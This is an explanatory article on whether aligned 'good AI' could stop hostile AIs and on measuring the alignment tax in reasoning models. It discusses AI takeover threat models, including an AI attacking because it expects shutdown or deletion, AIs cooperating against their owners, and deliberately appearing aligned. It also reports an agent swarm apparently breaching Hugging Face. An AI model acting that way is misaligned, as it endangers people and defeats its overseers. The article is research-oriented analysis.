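# Could a good AI prevent takeover by hostile AIs, and does making an AI safe make it weaker?

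## What does it mean for a good AI to stop hostile ones?

People could lose control of advanced AI systems, or use them to do harm on a very large scale. One common answer to both worries is that other AI systems will protect us. The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who told TIME in January 2024 that the contest would be "my good AI against your bad AI". The idea is attractive partly because nobody would have to stop building AI. Whether it works depends on how capable a safe system can be, and on how well defence holds up when attacker and defender both have AI.

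### Some basic concepts

The models behind today's chatbots get their abilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make the next prediction slightly better. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. LeCun told TIME that the text typically came to about 10 trillion fragments, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.

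Later training makes the text predictor useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores what the model does and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can use this to produce an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. For example, an agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

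Engineers design how an AI system learns but do not directly specify how it will behave, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Bengio describes how misalignment can arise when a developer gives a system a goal and safety rules written in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the goal is easy to reach within the rules, but if it is hard, the search for a solution tends to find interpretations that satisfy the rules' wording but not their intent, much as a good legal team finds loopholes for a client. Some intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining more control, are also useful for almost any goal.

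Misuse requires no such failure, because a system that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to hurt people. A hostile AI is one that is either misaligned or misused. A defensive AI, which LeCun calls a "good AI", does what its legitimate operators intend, and they use it to stop attacks by other AIs. It has to prevent takeover, in which an AI, or a group of people using one, gains irreversible control over decisions that matter to humanity.

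An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Axios (2026) described in August, is a recent example. People on both sides of the argument cite open-weight models as evidence for their view, because defenders and attackers can use the same system.

### The case for good AI

TIME asked LeCun about open-weight models and what would happen if attack turned out to be easier than defence. He said that society can either keep the technology secret and hope that bad actors never get it, or share it so widely that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind. He prefers openness. The interviewer then asked about a person with an urge to dominate who builds that urge into an AI. LeCun replied that there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police forces and armies do.

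The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-weight AI would remove. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. That is true but does little to support the analogy, because police prevail over armed citizens by having far more force and organisation. The comparison therefore supports relying on good AI only where it has a similar advantage. LeCun seems to accept this, since he says the good AIs will be smarter and the good side has to stay ahead.

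Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an open letter of July 2024 that superiority would come from computing power, or compute. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he wrote, governments and large institutions "will be able to check bad actors with less compute", as TIME reported. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied in the same article that not all large actors are benevolent. This seems right, because Zuckerberg's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that large actors can restrain small ones. Something else has to ensure that the large actors are good.

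Zuckerberg gave a longer version in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use theirs to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the world would be more secure than it is now. He wants many agents with different owners, and several leading AI companies whose models have different values, all keeping one another in check.

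Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks less of the defender than either of them. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which a single AI outgrows every rival and kills humanity in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely change. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, he argues, the second-strongest can surely install air filters and sensors in people's buildings. He also thinks the defender doesn't have to win outright, because a high probability that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Buterin calls all of this speculative, and he still favours alignment research and slowing down the development of superintelligent AI.

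### The reply

Some proponents argue that if everyone has an AI, the good AIs will win because there are more good people than bad. LeCun holds at least the premise about people, having agreed on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that people are fundamentally good. Bengio grants that premise for the sake of argument but disputes the two steps that follow. A good person's AI may still behave badly because it is misaligned. And a majority of good AIs may lose to a minority of bad ones, because the attacker chooses the weapon and when to use it. Bengio's example is a pathogen, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once while the defender is still looking for a cure. He says people should certainly try to find countermeasures, but he doesn't think anyone can count on finding them in time.

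Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022). ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) He argues that AI chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building a harmless system therefore solves nothing, because a system that is only harmless, like a sponge, won't stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. Somebody has to use AI for what he calls a pivotal act, a step large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned system. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power the real task would take. An AI that is safe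 only because it is weak couldn't carry out a pivotal act. On his view, then, the defender has to be strong enough to be dangerous itself, and its builders have to align it correctly on the first critical attempt.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that a single unaligned system, once it is powerful enough, will succeed in killing everyone. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI orders proteins by email and works its way up to lethal, self-replicating machines. The victims have no comparable AI of their own, so Buterin's complaint about the 2027 scenario applies almost unchanged. If a second AI of nearly equal strength is watching for such orders, the attack may fail, and then nobody has to burn any chips. But Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to avoid if attack is so much easier than defence that a near-equal rival can't help.

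The disputants mean different things by "stopping" a hostile AI. LeCun means hunting it down. Buterin would mostly rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, making people and infrastructure harder to hurt while letting the hostile AI exist. Yudkowsky means preventing anyone from building it. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. An AI that can find software flaws before an attacker does may be years away from one that could enforce a worldwide ban, and showing that the first task is feasible is little evidence that the second is.

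### Five conditions

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, blames several separate problems for the likely failure of good AIs: an imbalance between offence and defence, people's lack of trust in the good AIs, limits on resources, and the need to prevent bad AIs from arising at all. It helps to take the optimistic claim apart in a similar way. A good AI will stop hostile ones only if all of the following are true:

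1. An aligned system exists.
2. It exists in time, before a hostile system can do irreversible damage.
3. It is strong enough relative to the hostile system.
4. Defence is feasible at that relative strength.
5. People trust the system and allow it to act.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five conditions is 80% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice they aren't independent, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. For example, a stronger defender makes defence easier but is harder to trust.

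Proponents tend to assume that an aligned system will exist. Zuckerberg argues for this in the Meta essay, saying that people won't hand their private affairs to agents that act against them, so the industry will have solved alignment by the time billions of people use such agents. But mass adoption would show only that agents behave well in everyday tasks at their level of ability at the time. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at higher levels, and he singles out the problem of a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. Zuckerberg also defines alignment as serving each user's own goals, within legal and safety limits. An agent aligned in this sense is as useful to a criminal as to anyone else, except where those limits hold.

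The alignment tax can affect both when a defending AI is ready and how strong it is. The term usually means any disadvantage of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, such as more work, later release or lower performance. A delay could leave the defender too late. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is very valuable. If a careful developer has a two-month lead but its alignment work takes three months, a careless competitor reaches the same capability a month before the defence is ready.

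Lower performance weakens a defender relative to an attacker. If a defender has three times the attacker's compute, but its aligned model needs twice as much compute as an unaligned one to do the same work, its effective advantage falls from three times to one and a half times. That may be plenty or far too little, and the alignment tax alone doesn't determine which.

Whether a good AI can stop hostile ones depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources a defender needs to counter an attacker with a given amount. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin note in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) that a defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. If winning in a single area, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover, excellent defences elsewhere don't make up for a weakness there. They conclude that the balance is uncertain,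 and that humanity might face a takeover even if researchers had solved alignment. They acknowledge that knowledge about such threats comes from extrapolation, analogy and thought experiment, so their argument gives reason to doubt that a good AI could prevent a takeover but doesn't show that it couldn't.

A hostile AI can break the law, for example by spending stolen money or copying itself onto hacked machines. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI has to obey the law because its operators are liable for what it does, and that an AI police force might have to wait for a crime inside its own territory before acting. However, the defender may have lawful access to funds, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

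### Three cases

A good part of the disagreement is about which situation people expect to be in.

In one case, a single hostile AI is far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky's examples are of this kind, and so is the 2027 scenario. The proponents of good AI don't claim to have an answer to it. Buterin says defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. Zuckerberg worries about an AI that improves itself until it gets a hundred times as much intelligence out of each unit of electric power, at which point it could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. An AI that holds a share *s* of all compute and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else outweighs the rest once *s* exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), which is just under 1% for *k* = 100, assuming nobody else gets the same gain. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies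 will reach self-improvement at around the same time, and he wants them to keep most of their compute working on people's own goals. He admits it is unclear whether anyone could expect such systems to be benevolent.

The dispute over this case is about how likely it is. LeCun thinks it preposterous that someone will switch on a gigantic computer and it will take over the world minutes later. In *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), a transcript of his talk at UN Open Source Week, he says that human-level AI is more than two or three years away, and that AI systems can improve themselves only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But coding and mathematics make up a large part of AI research, so this exception covers much of what an AI would need to pull ahead.

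In another case, many AIs of similar strength exist side by side. LeCun, Zuckerberg and Buterin have this world in mind, and Bengio's reply about first strikes addresses it. Bengio notes that bargains between rivals hold only while neither side can defeat the other with high enough certainty. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, but also on whether the AIs actually check one another. If many of them share the same training flaw, or find it useful to cooperate against their owners, having many AIs offers little protection.

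Both camps pay much less attention to the remaining case, in which a hostile AI attacks even though it is weaker than its opponents. Barten and Martin call this a "blitz". The attacker might be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as a person at long-term planning, and it would exploit existing weaknesses in power grids, finance or communications. Barten and Martin disagree with some people who argue that an AI would never take such a long shot. They say it might if it expects its developer to shut it down or delete it, overestimates its chances, or wants something short of world control. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success.

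Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 somebody broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it. This was a hacking test that went wrong, not a bid for power. Zuckerberg cites the aftermath as evidence for his side, because the defenders used openly available models to patch the holes. A weak attacker is the easiest kind to beat if somebody has built the defences before it acts, so timing is a much bigger worry here than relative strength.

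## What is an alignment tax, and how is it measured?

According to Wiktionary, the term "alignment tax" first appears in an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. The tax is what he loses by insisting on the first.

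Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about time in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, and the other cuts every corner. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. His evidence is mostly analogy. For example, NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Such analogies make some delay plausible, but the 50% figure is a judgement.

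*Alignment Tax*, an Alignment Forum entry by markovial and Dakara, explains that the tax could in principle be anything from zero to prohibitive. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. The authors expect the tax to fall somewhere in between. The no-tax argument applies only to developers who mean well, since somebody planning an attack would still want an AI that helps with attacks.

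### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means the aligned model is worse at something than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computation and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

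Leike roughly guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on small language models trained to resist adversarial inputs, and found a cost that does grow with model size. The computation needed to bring the attackers' success rate below 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Pretraining costs grow faster, so this part of the development tax would shrink as a share of the total. However, the study covers only one kind of attack, on models far simpler than a modern agent.

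The time-to-deployment tax comes from steps that have to happen in order. People write example answers, and the model learns from them. People then compare the model's new answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning uses those predictions as rewards. This process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but about three by the time Leike wrote his post, because the company could reuse much of its data and code. He warned against expecting this improvement to continue, because the same methods won't work once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

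Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2027 scenario that Buterin criticised, drew nearly the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), calling them performance, cost and date. He argued that their importance depends on the contest. If one project's AI suddenly improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build will lose. If billions of AI agents instead come to dominate the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and the cheapest and most capable designs win. A defender facing a runaway rival therefore needs its model on time, even if that makes the model more expensive.

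*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) makes a different distinction, between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method can have one without the other. Reinforcement learning in complex, realistic environments might produce a very capable agent but be far too expensive to train. Training a model only to predict text is cheaper, but Hubinger points out that this is irrelevant if only reinforcement learning can produce a powerful system. A weak model is also a disadvantage every time somebody uses it, whereas a developer pays for training once.

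### Measuring the tax in computation

The simplest way to measure a performance tax is to subtract one test score from another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre stands for the parameters of the pretrained model, and θ_safe for its parameters after safety training. If the score falls from 70 to 67, the tax is three points. But this doesn't tell a defender whether three points are cheap or expensive to win back.

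Leike proposed measuring the alignment tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs. If the model can regain its lost performance by using *T*% more computation at inference (while it is working on a task), the tax is *T*%. This works because developers can usually trade performance against cost, which is why a commenter under *Three kinds of competitiveness* preferred to treat the two as a single quantity.

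One way to spend the extra computation is best-of-*N* sampling. The model writes *N* separate answers to the same problem, a scoring program (often a second AI, called a reward model) rates each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) writes this as

ŷ = arg max r(x, yᵢ)

where x is the problem, the yᵢ are the answers, and r is the score.

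If an aligned model has to answer everything twice to match an unaligned one, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100% (ignoring the computation used to score the answers). If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one answer on the rest, it writes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task on average, so the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives the tax as 40% because he multiplied four by 10% and forgot that the model would have written one of those four answers anyway, as a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out. In general, if a model needs *N* answers on a share *p* of its tasks and one answer on the rest, the tax is *p*(*N* − 1).

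The number of attempts an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one depends on why it fails. Suppose the unaligned model solves 51% of a set of problems, while the aligned model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Two attempts give it a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of being right at least once, so it can match the unaligned model with a 100% tax if something reliably picks out the right answer. But a score of 30% could also mean that the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, in which case more attempts would not raise its score.

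Picking out the right answer is often hard. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the usual ways of choosing among many answers, such as majority voting and especially reward models, did poorly compared with a perfect checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that a checker does more harm by accepting a wrong answer, which ends the search in failure, than by rejecting a correct one, since the model can then try again. Ordinary software tests make the more harmful mistake, because an incorrect program can pass them. Leike's percentage therefore depends on the task as well as the model. A defender can often confirm a suspected software flaw by triggering it, but there is no such quick test for a long-term plan.

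### Converting a tax into a delay

AI gets cheaper over time, so a higher cost is roughly equivalent to a delay. Let *T* now be a fraction, so that a 100% tax is *T* = 1, and let *G* be the factor by which the price of a given capability falls each year. An aligned system costs 1 + *T* times as much as an unaligned one. After *t* years its price has fallen by a factor of *G*^*t*, and it reaches today's unaligned price when *G*^*t* = 1 + *T*. Hence:

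lag in years = ln(1 + *T*) / ln(*G*)

This is the delay for a defender with a fixed budget, but one that can pay more doesn't have to wait. The delay also never goes away by itself, because the attacker's costs keep falling too.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated *G* from archived prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They looked at models that offered the best combination of price and test score at the time, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The formula then gives these delays, which are illustrations rather than forecasts:

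| Tax | Delay if *G* = 5 | Delay if *G* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 0.5 months |
| 30% | 2.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 900% | 17.2 months | 12.0 months |

The logarithm makes large taxes less damaging than they look. A 900% tax is nine times as large as a 100% tax, but the delay is only about three times as long. Small taxes can still matter in a close race. A 30% tax would use up most of the two-month lead that Zuckerberg considers very valuable.

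The result is sensitive to *G*, which nobody knows very precisely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also gives a factor of 5 to 10, as a very rough estimate, but in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that prices fall 13-fold a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 100% tax in a little over three months. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for capability fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period. At that rate, offsetting a 100% tax would take about sixteen months. Much of the gap is because Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, while the others track the cheapest way to reach a given level of capability. A defender would presumably look for the cheapest option, so the faster estimates seem more relevant. But Gundlach and colleagues'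 own estimates ranged from a 1.7-fold yearly fall for the weakest group of models on a science test to a 31-fold fall for the strongest.

Cheaper hardware and price competition don't help a defender with a fixed stock of chips. After trying to remove both effects, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a yearly factor of about 3 to better algorithms. With *G* = 3, a 100% tax sets the defender back about seven and a half months.

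Progress also has to continue at much the same pace for someone who can't increase their spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of tasks AI can complete grew just as fast when the AI's cost was capped at a set fraction of a person's. But Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science test improved about half as fast once they held cost fixed, though the difference was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering.

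The conversion fails completely when no amount of extra computation restores the missing ability. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation at inference. If a developer gave up that training for safety, *T* would be infinite for those tasks. The delay would then be however long researchers took to find a safe way to produce the same ability, and we can't estimate that time from falling prices.

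### What counts as the unaligned model?

The pretrained model is a poor baseline for measuring the alignment tax, even though every developer has one. It may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Leike writes that such models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you". When OpenAI had people compare answers, they preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. Measured against this baseline, the alignment tax is heavily negative, because having more than a hundred times as many parameters didn't make up for leaving alignment out.

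This is good news for companies that sell chatbots, but much less so for defenders. Following instructions is part of alignment, but it is also a capability that criminals want. An attacker would use a model that follows any instruction, including harmful ones, rather than a raw text predictor, so a defender should measure its tax against that model. Both models then gain from following instructions, and the gain cancels out. The tax is whatever the defender loses by adding the other properties it needs, such as honesty, refusing to help with attacks and accepting correction. If the threat is a misaligned AI that nobody directs, the defender should instead compare its model with the most capable agent a careless developer could train.

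The tax also depends on how much alignment a developer does, and one who does hardly any can report a tax close to zero. Canale therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model from a stated starting point to a fixed level of safety, or as the amount of training computation equivalent to that loss. He sets a separate target for each kind of risk, such as deception or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), since some targets may be much harder to meet than others. A system trusted to defend a power grid without supervision has to meet stricter targets than a chatbot, so its tax could be higher than any measured on chatbots.

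## Does alignment training make today's models weaker?

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first measurements of the alignment tax in 2021 and 2022, and most were reassuring. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that light interventions, such as opening every conversation with examples of helpful and honest behaviour, didn't weaken large models. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it got worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Also in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training for helpfulness and harmlessness made their small models worse on standard tests but their large ones slightly better. Yong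 Lin and colleagues (2023) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment gave a good compromise between alignment and ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a similar result for what was then the strongest model. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before alignment training and 74.0% after it. The performance losses became much larger once developers began training models to reason at length, but before then one could reasonably think that alignment training weakened only small models.

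### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of words of it, before it answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied a simplified version of how developers make such a model safe. The developer takes a model that follows instructions, trains it to reason, and afterwards trains it to refuse harmful requests. For the reasoning stage they used s1.1-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that others had already trained. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times and letting every weight change. (Fine-tuning here means training a finished model to reproduce example answers.)

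They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, each harmful question comes with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning before the answer, which a different reasoning model wrote. To measure harmfulness, they put 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and had another AI judge the answers. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 and MATH500, which consist of competition mathematics, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. All figures are percentages:

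| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight chips almost eliminated harmful answers, but it took away more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions, nearly twice as many as before its reasoning training. Because the two methods reached different levels of safety, these results don't show how much reasoning ability each would take away at the same level, which is the comparison a defender needs.

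The pattern varied by model. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by one point, but it only reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of another model, LIMO, by 8 points without making the model safer.

Short refusals may do so much more damage because they also train the model to think briefly about other problems. Fine-tuning makes every word of the training examples more likely, and in DirectRefusal many of those words are the same brief thought, repeated a thousand times. The model uses the same weights to think about a bomb recipe and a geometry problem, and nothing in the data encourages it to keep thinking at length about geometry. SafeChain's examples include long reasoning as well as refusals. This explanation is an inference from the results, but it fits them. Huang and colleagues also conjecture that examples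 do less harm when they resemble what the model would have written anyway. SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in their test was weakened least.

### Is the loss due to safety or to the training data?

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that conjecture by changing how the safety examples were worded. Before training the model, they had it restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original where the new version was too long-winded or turned into commentary about the task. Then they fine-tuned all the model's weights, as before.

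They did this with DirectRefusal and with two other datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, whose examples include some reasoning about safety. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training. Afterwards it averaged:

| Safety examples | Original wording | Model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
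| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting prevented about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning, while the average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the original examples reduced the reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, and the rewritten ones reduced it to 60.1%. Safety fell more in this version on one set of jailbreaks, from 91.6% safe responses to 82.0%.

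This is good evidence that much of the tax comes from the way people teach safety. It also complicates the idea that short refusals cause the damage, since R1-ACT contains safety reasoning and did almost as much damage as DirectRefusal. But mismatched wording can't be the whole explanation either, because rewriting STAR-1 barely helped. Having a model rewrite a thousand copies of a stock phrase probably also makes them more varied, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of repetition.

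Much of the training may also be unnecessary. Xie and colleagues found that just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten STAR-1 examples raised it to 98.2%. They conclude that the model can already identify harmful requests and needs only a little training to act on that ability. Reasoning accuracy kept falling as they added more of the original DirectRefusal examples.

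### Changing less of the model

If a model's behavior needs only a slight adjustment, a small change to its weights should be enough. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that ordinary fine-tuning on refusals had changed a 14-billion-parameter model's weights much more than that.

Each layer of a model uses matrices, or tables of numbers, to turn its input into its output. The rank of a change to a matrix is roughly the number of independent directions in which the change alters the output. Earlier research had found that one or a few directions largely control whether a model refuses a request, but in most layers fine-tuning produced changes with an effective rank of about 40 to 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that the extra changes were disturbing the weights used for reasoning.

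To prevent this, they used an existing technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original matrix *W* and learns only an addition to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so the rank of the change can't exceed *r*. The constant *α* scales the change. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers, whereas LoRA with *r* = 1 adjusts 10,000.

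A rank of 1 was enough. LoRA training on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had done so much damage, made models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding and the 8-billion one slightly worse at AIME, while the 7-billion one improved.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose a system has learned one rule for reasoning and now trains on safety data. The features that matter for reasoning appear in the safety data only as faint noise, which has nothing to do with the right answer. Unrestricted training continues until the system ignores that noise, and so it erases the reasoning rule, even though the two tasks never conflicted. Low-rank training has too little room to do this once it has fitted the safety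 task. They prove that, apart from a negligible term, the damage is at most

*C* × Δ / *D*

where *C* is the error of a system that gives no useful output on the original task, Δ is the surplus rank beyond what safety needs, and *D* measures how many directions the original ability is spread across. With a surplus of 1 and *D* = 118.5, one of the values in their simulations, the limit is less than 1% of *C*. With *D* = 1.2 it is 83%, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

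The theory predicts that LoRA will work badly when the ability to be preserved is simple. LoRA did fail on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but doesn't reason at length. But that model was also much smaller than the others, so its size could be part of the reason.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed most of the loss without changing the data, and Xie and colleagues removed much of it without restricting changes to the weights. The worst damage therefore seems to require both unsuitable examples and unrestricted changes to the weights. When Xie and colleagues combined rewritten examples with a form of LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%, and its safety score reached 98.7%. However, the original examples had no effect on safety in that setup, although LoRA had worked well with them for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, probably because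 the training settings differed. The method is therefore less reliable than either result alone suggests.

### Reinforcement learning without the loss

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of example refusals for most of the training. Much like *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, it defines the safety tax as a drop in score, but it measures the drop on harmless reasoning tasks and counts any improvement as a tax of zero.

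Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step it calculates one adjustment to the weights that would improve safety, *g*ₛ, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two point in broadly compatible directions, it uses both. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety adjustment:

*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ

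Suppose a model had only two weights, with *g*ₛ = (3, −2) and *g*ᵣ = (0, 1). The inner product is −2, and the formula changes the safety adjustment to (3, 0). The model still moves three units in the direction that matters only for safety, but the adjustment no longer worsens reasoning. This guarantee is exact only for infinitely small steps. With larger steps, some loss of reasoning ability can accumulate, and Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on that loss that grows with the square of the step size. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a related projection to protect general abilities.

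The results are much better than those from simple fine-tuning. Average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose by 1.5 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 0.7 in a 7-billion model and rose by 0.5 in a 14-billion model. Safety scores rose from between 31% and 66% to between 83% and 94%. The 7-billion model's score fell much further on one coding test than on average, from 39.8% to 33.7%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

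The projection accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, and about one point lower on the coding test. Even a standard reinforcement learning method with a single reward for safety lowered that model's scores by less than 4 points on average. One plausible reason for the small drop is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, so the mismatch that Xie and colleagues identified hardly arises.

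The tax may not be zero, however, because Sun and colleagues' models practised mathematics and coding during safety training, while the models they started from did not. A careless developer could use the same computation to train reasoning alone and might end up with a stronger model.

Other researchers are trying to avoid the loss at different stages of training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing while it generates its own safety examples, and reports favourable trade-offs on two families of reasoning models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds alignment data to the pretraining text and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning without making models less safe. If that holds widely, developers would have less lost safety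 to restore. The result is compatible with the jump in harmful answers that Huang and colleagues saw, because s1.1-32B had learned to reason by imitating worked examples instead.

### Losses that accuracy tests miss

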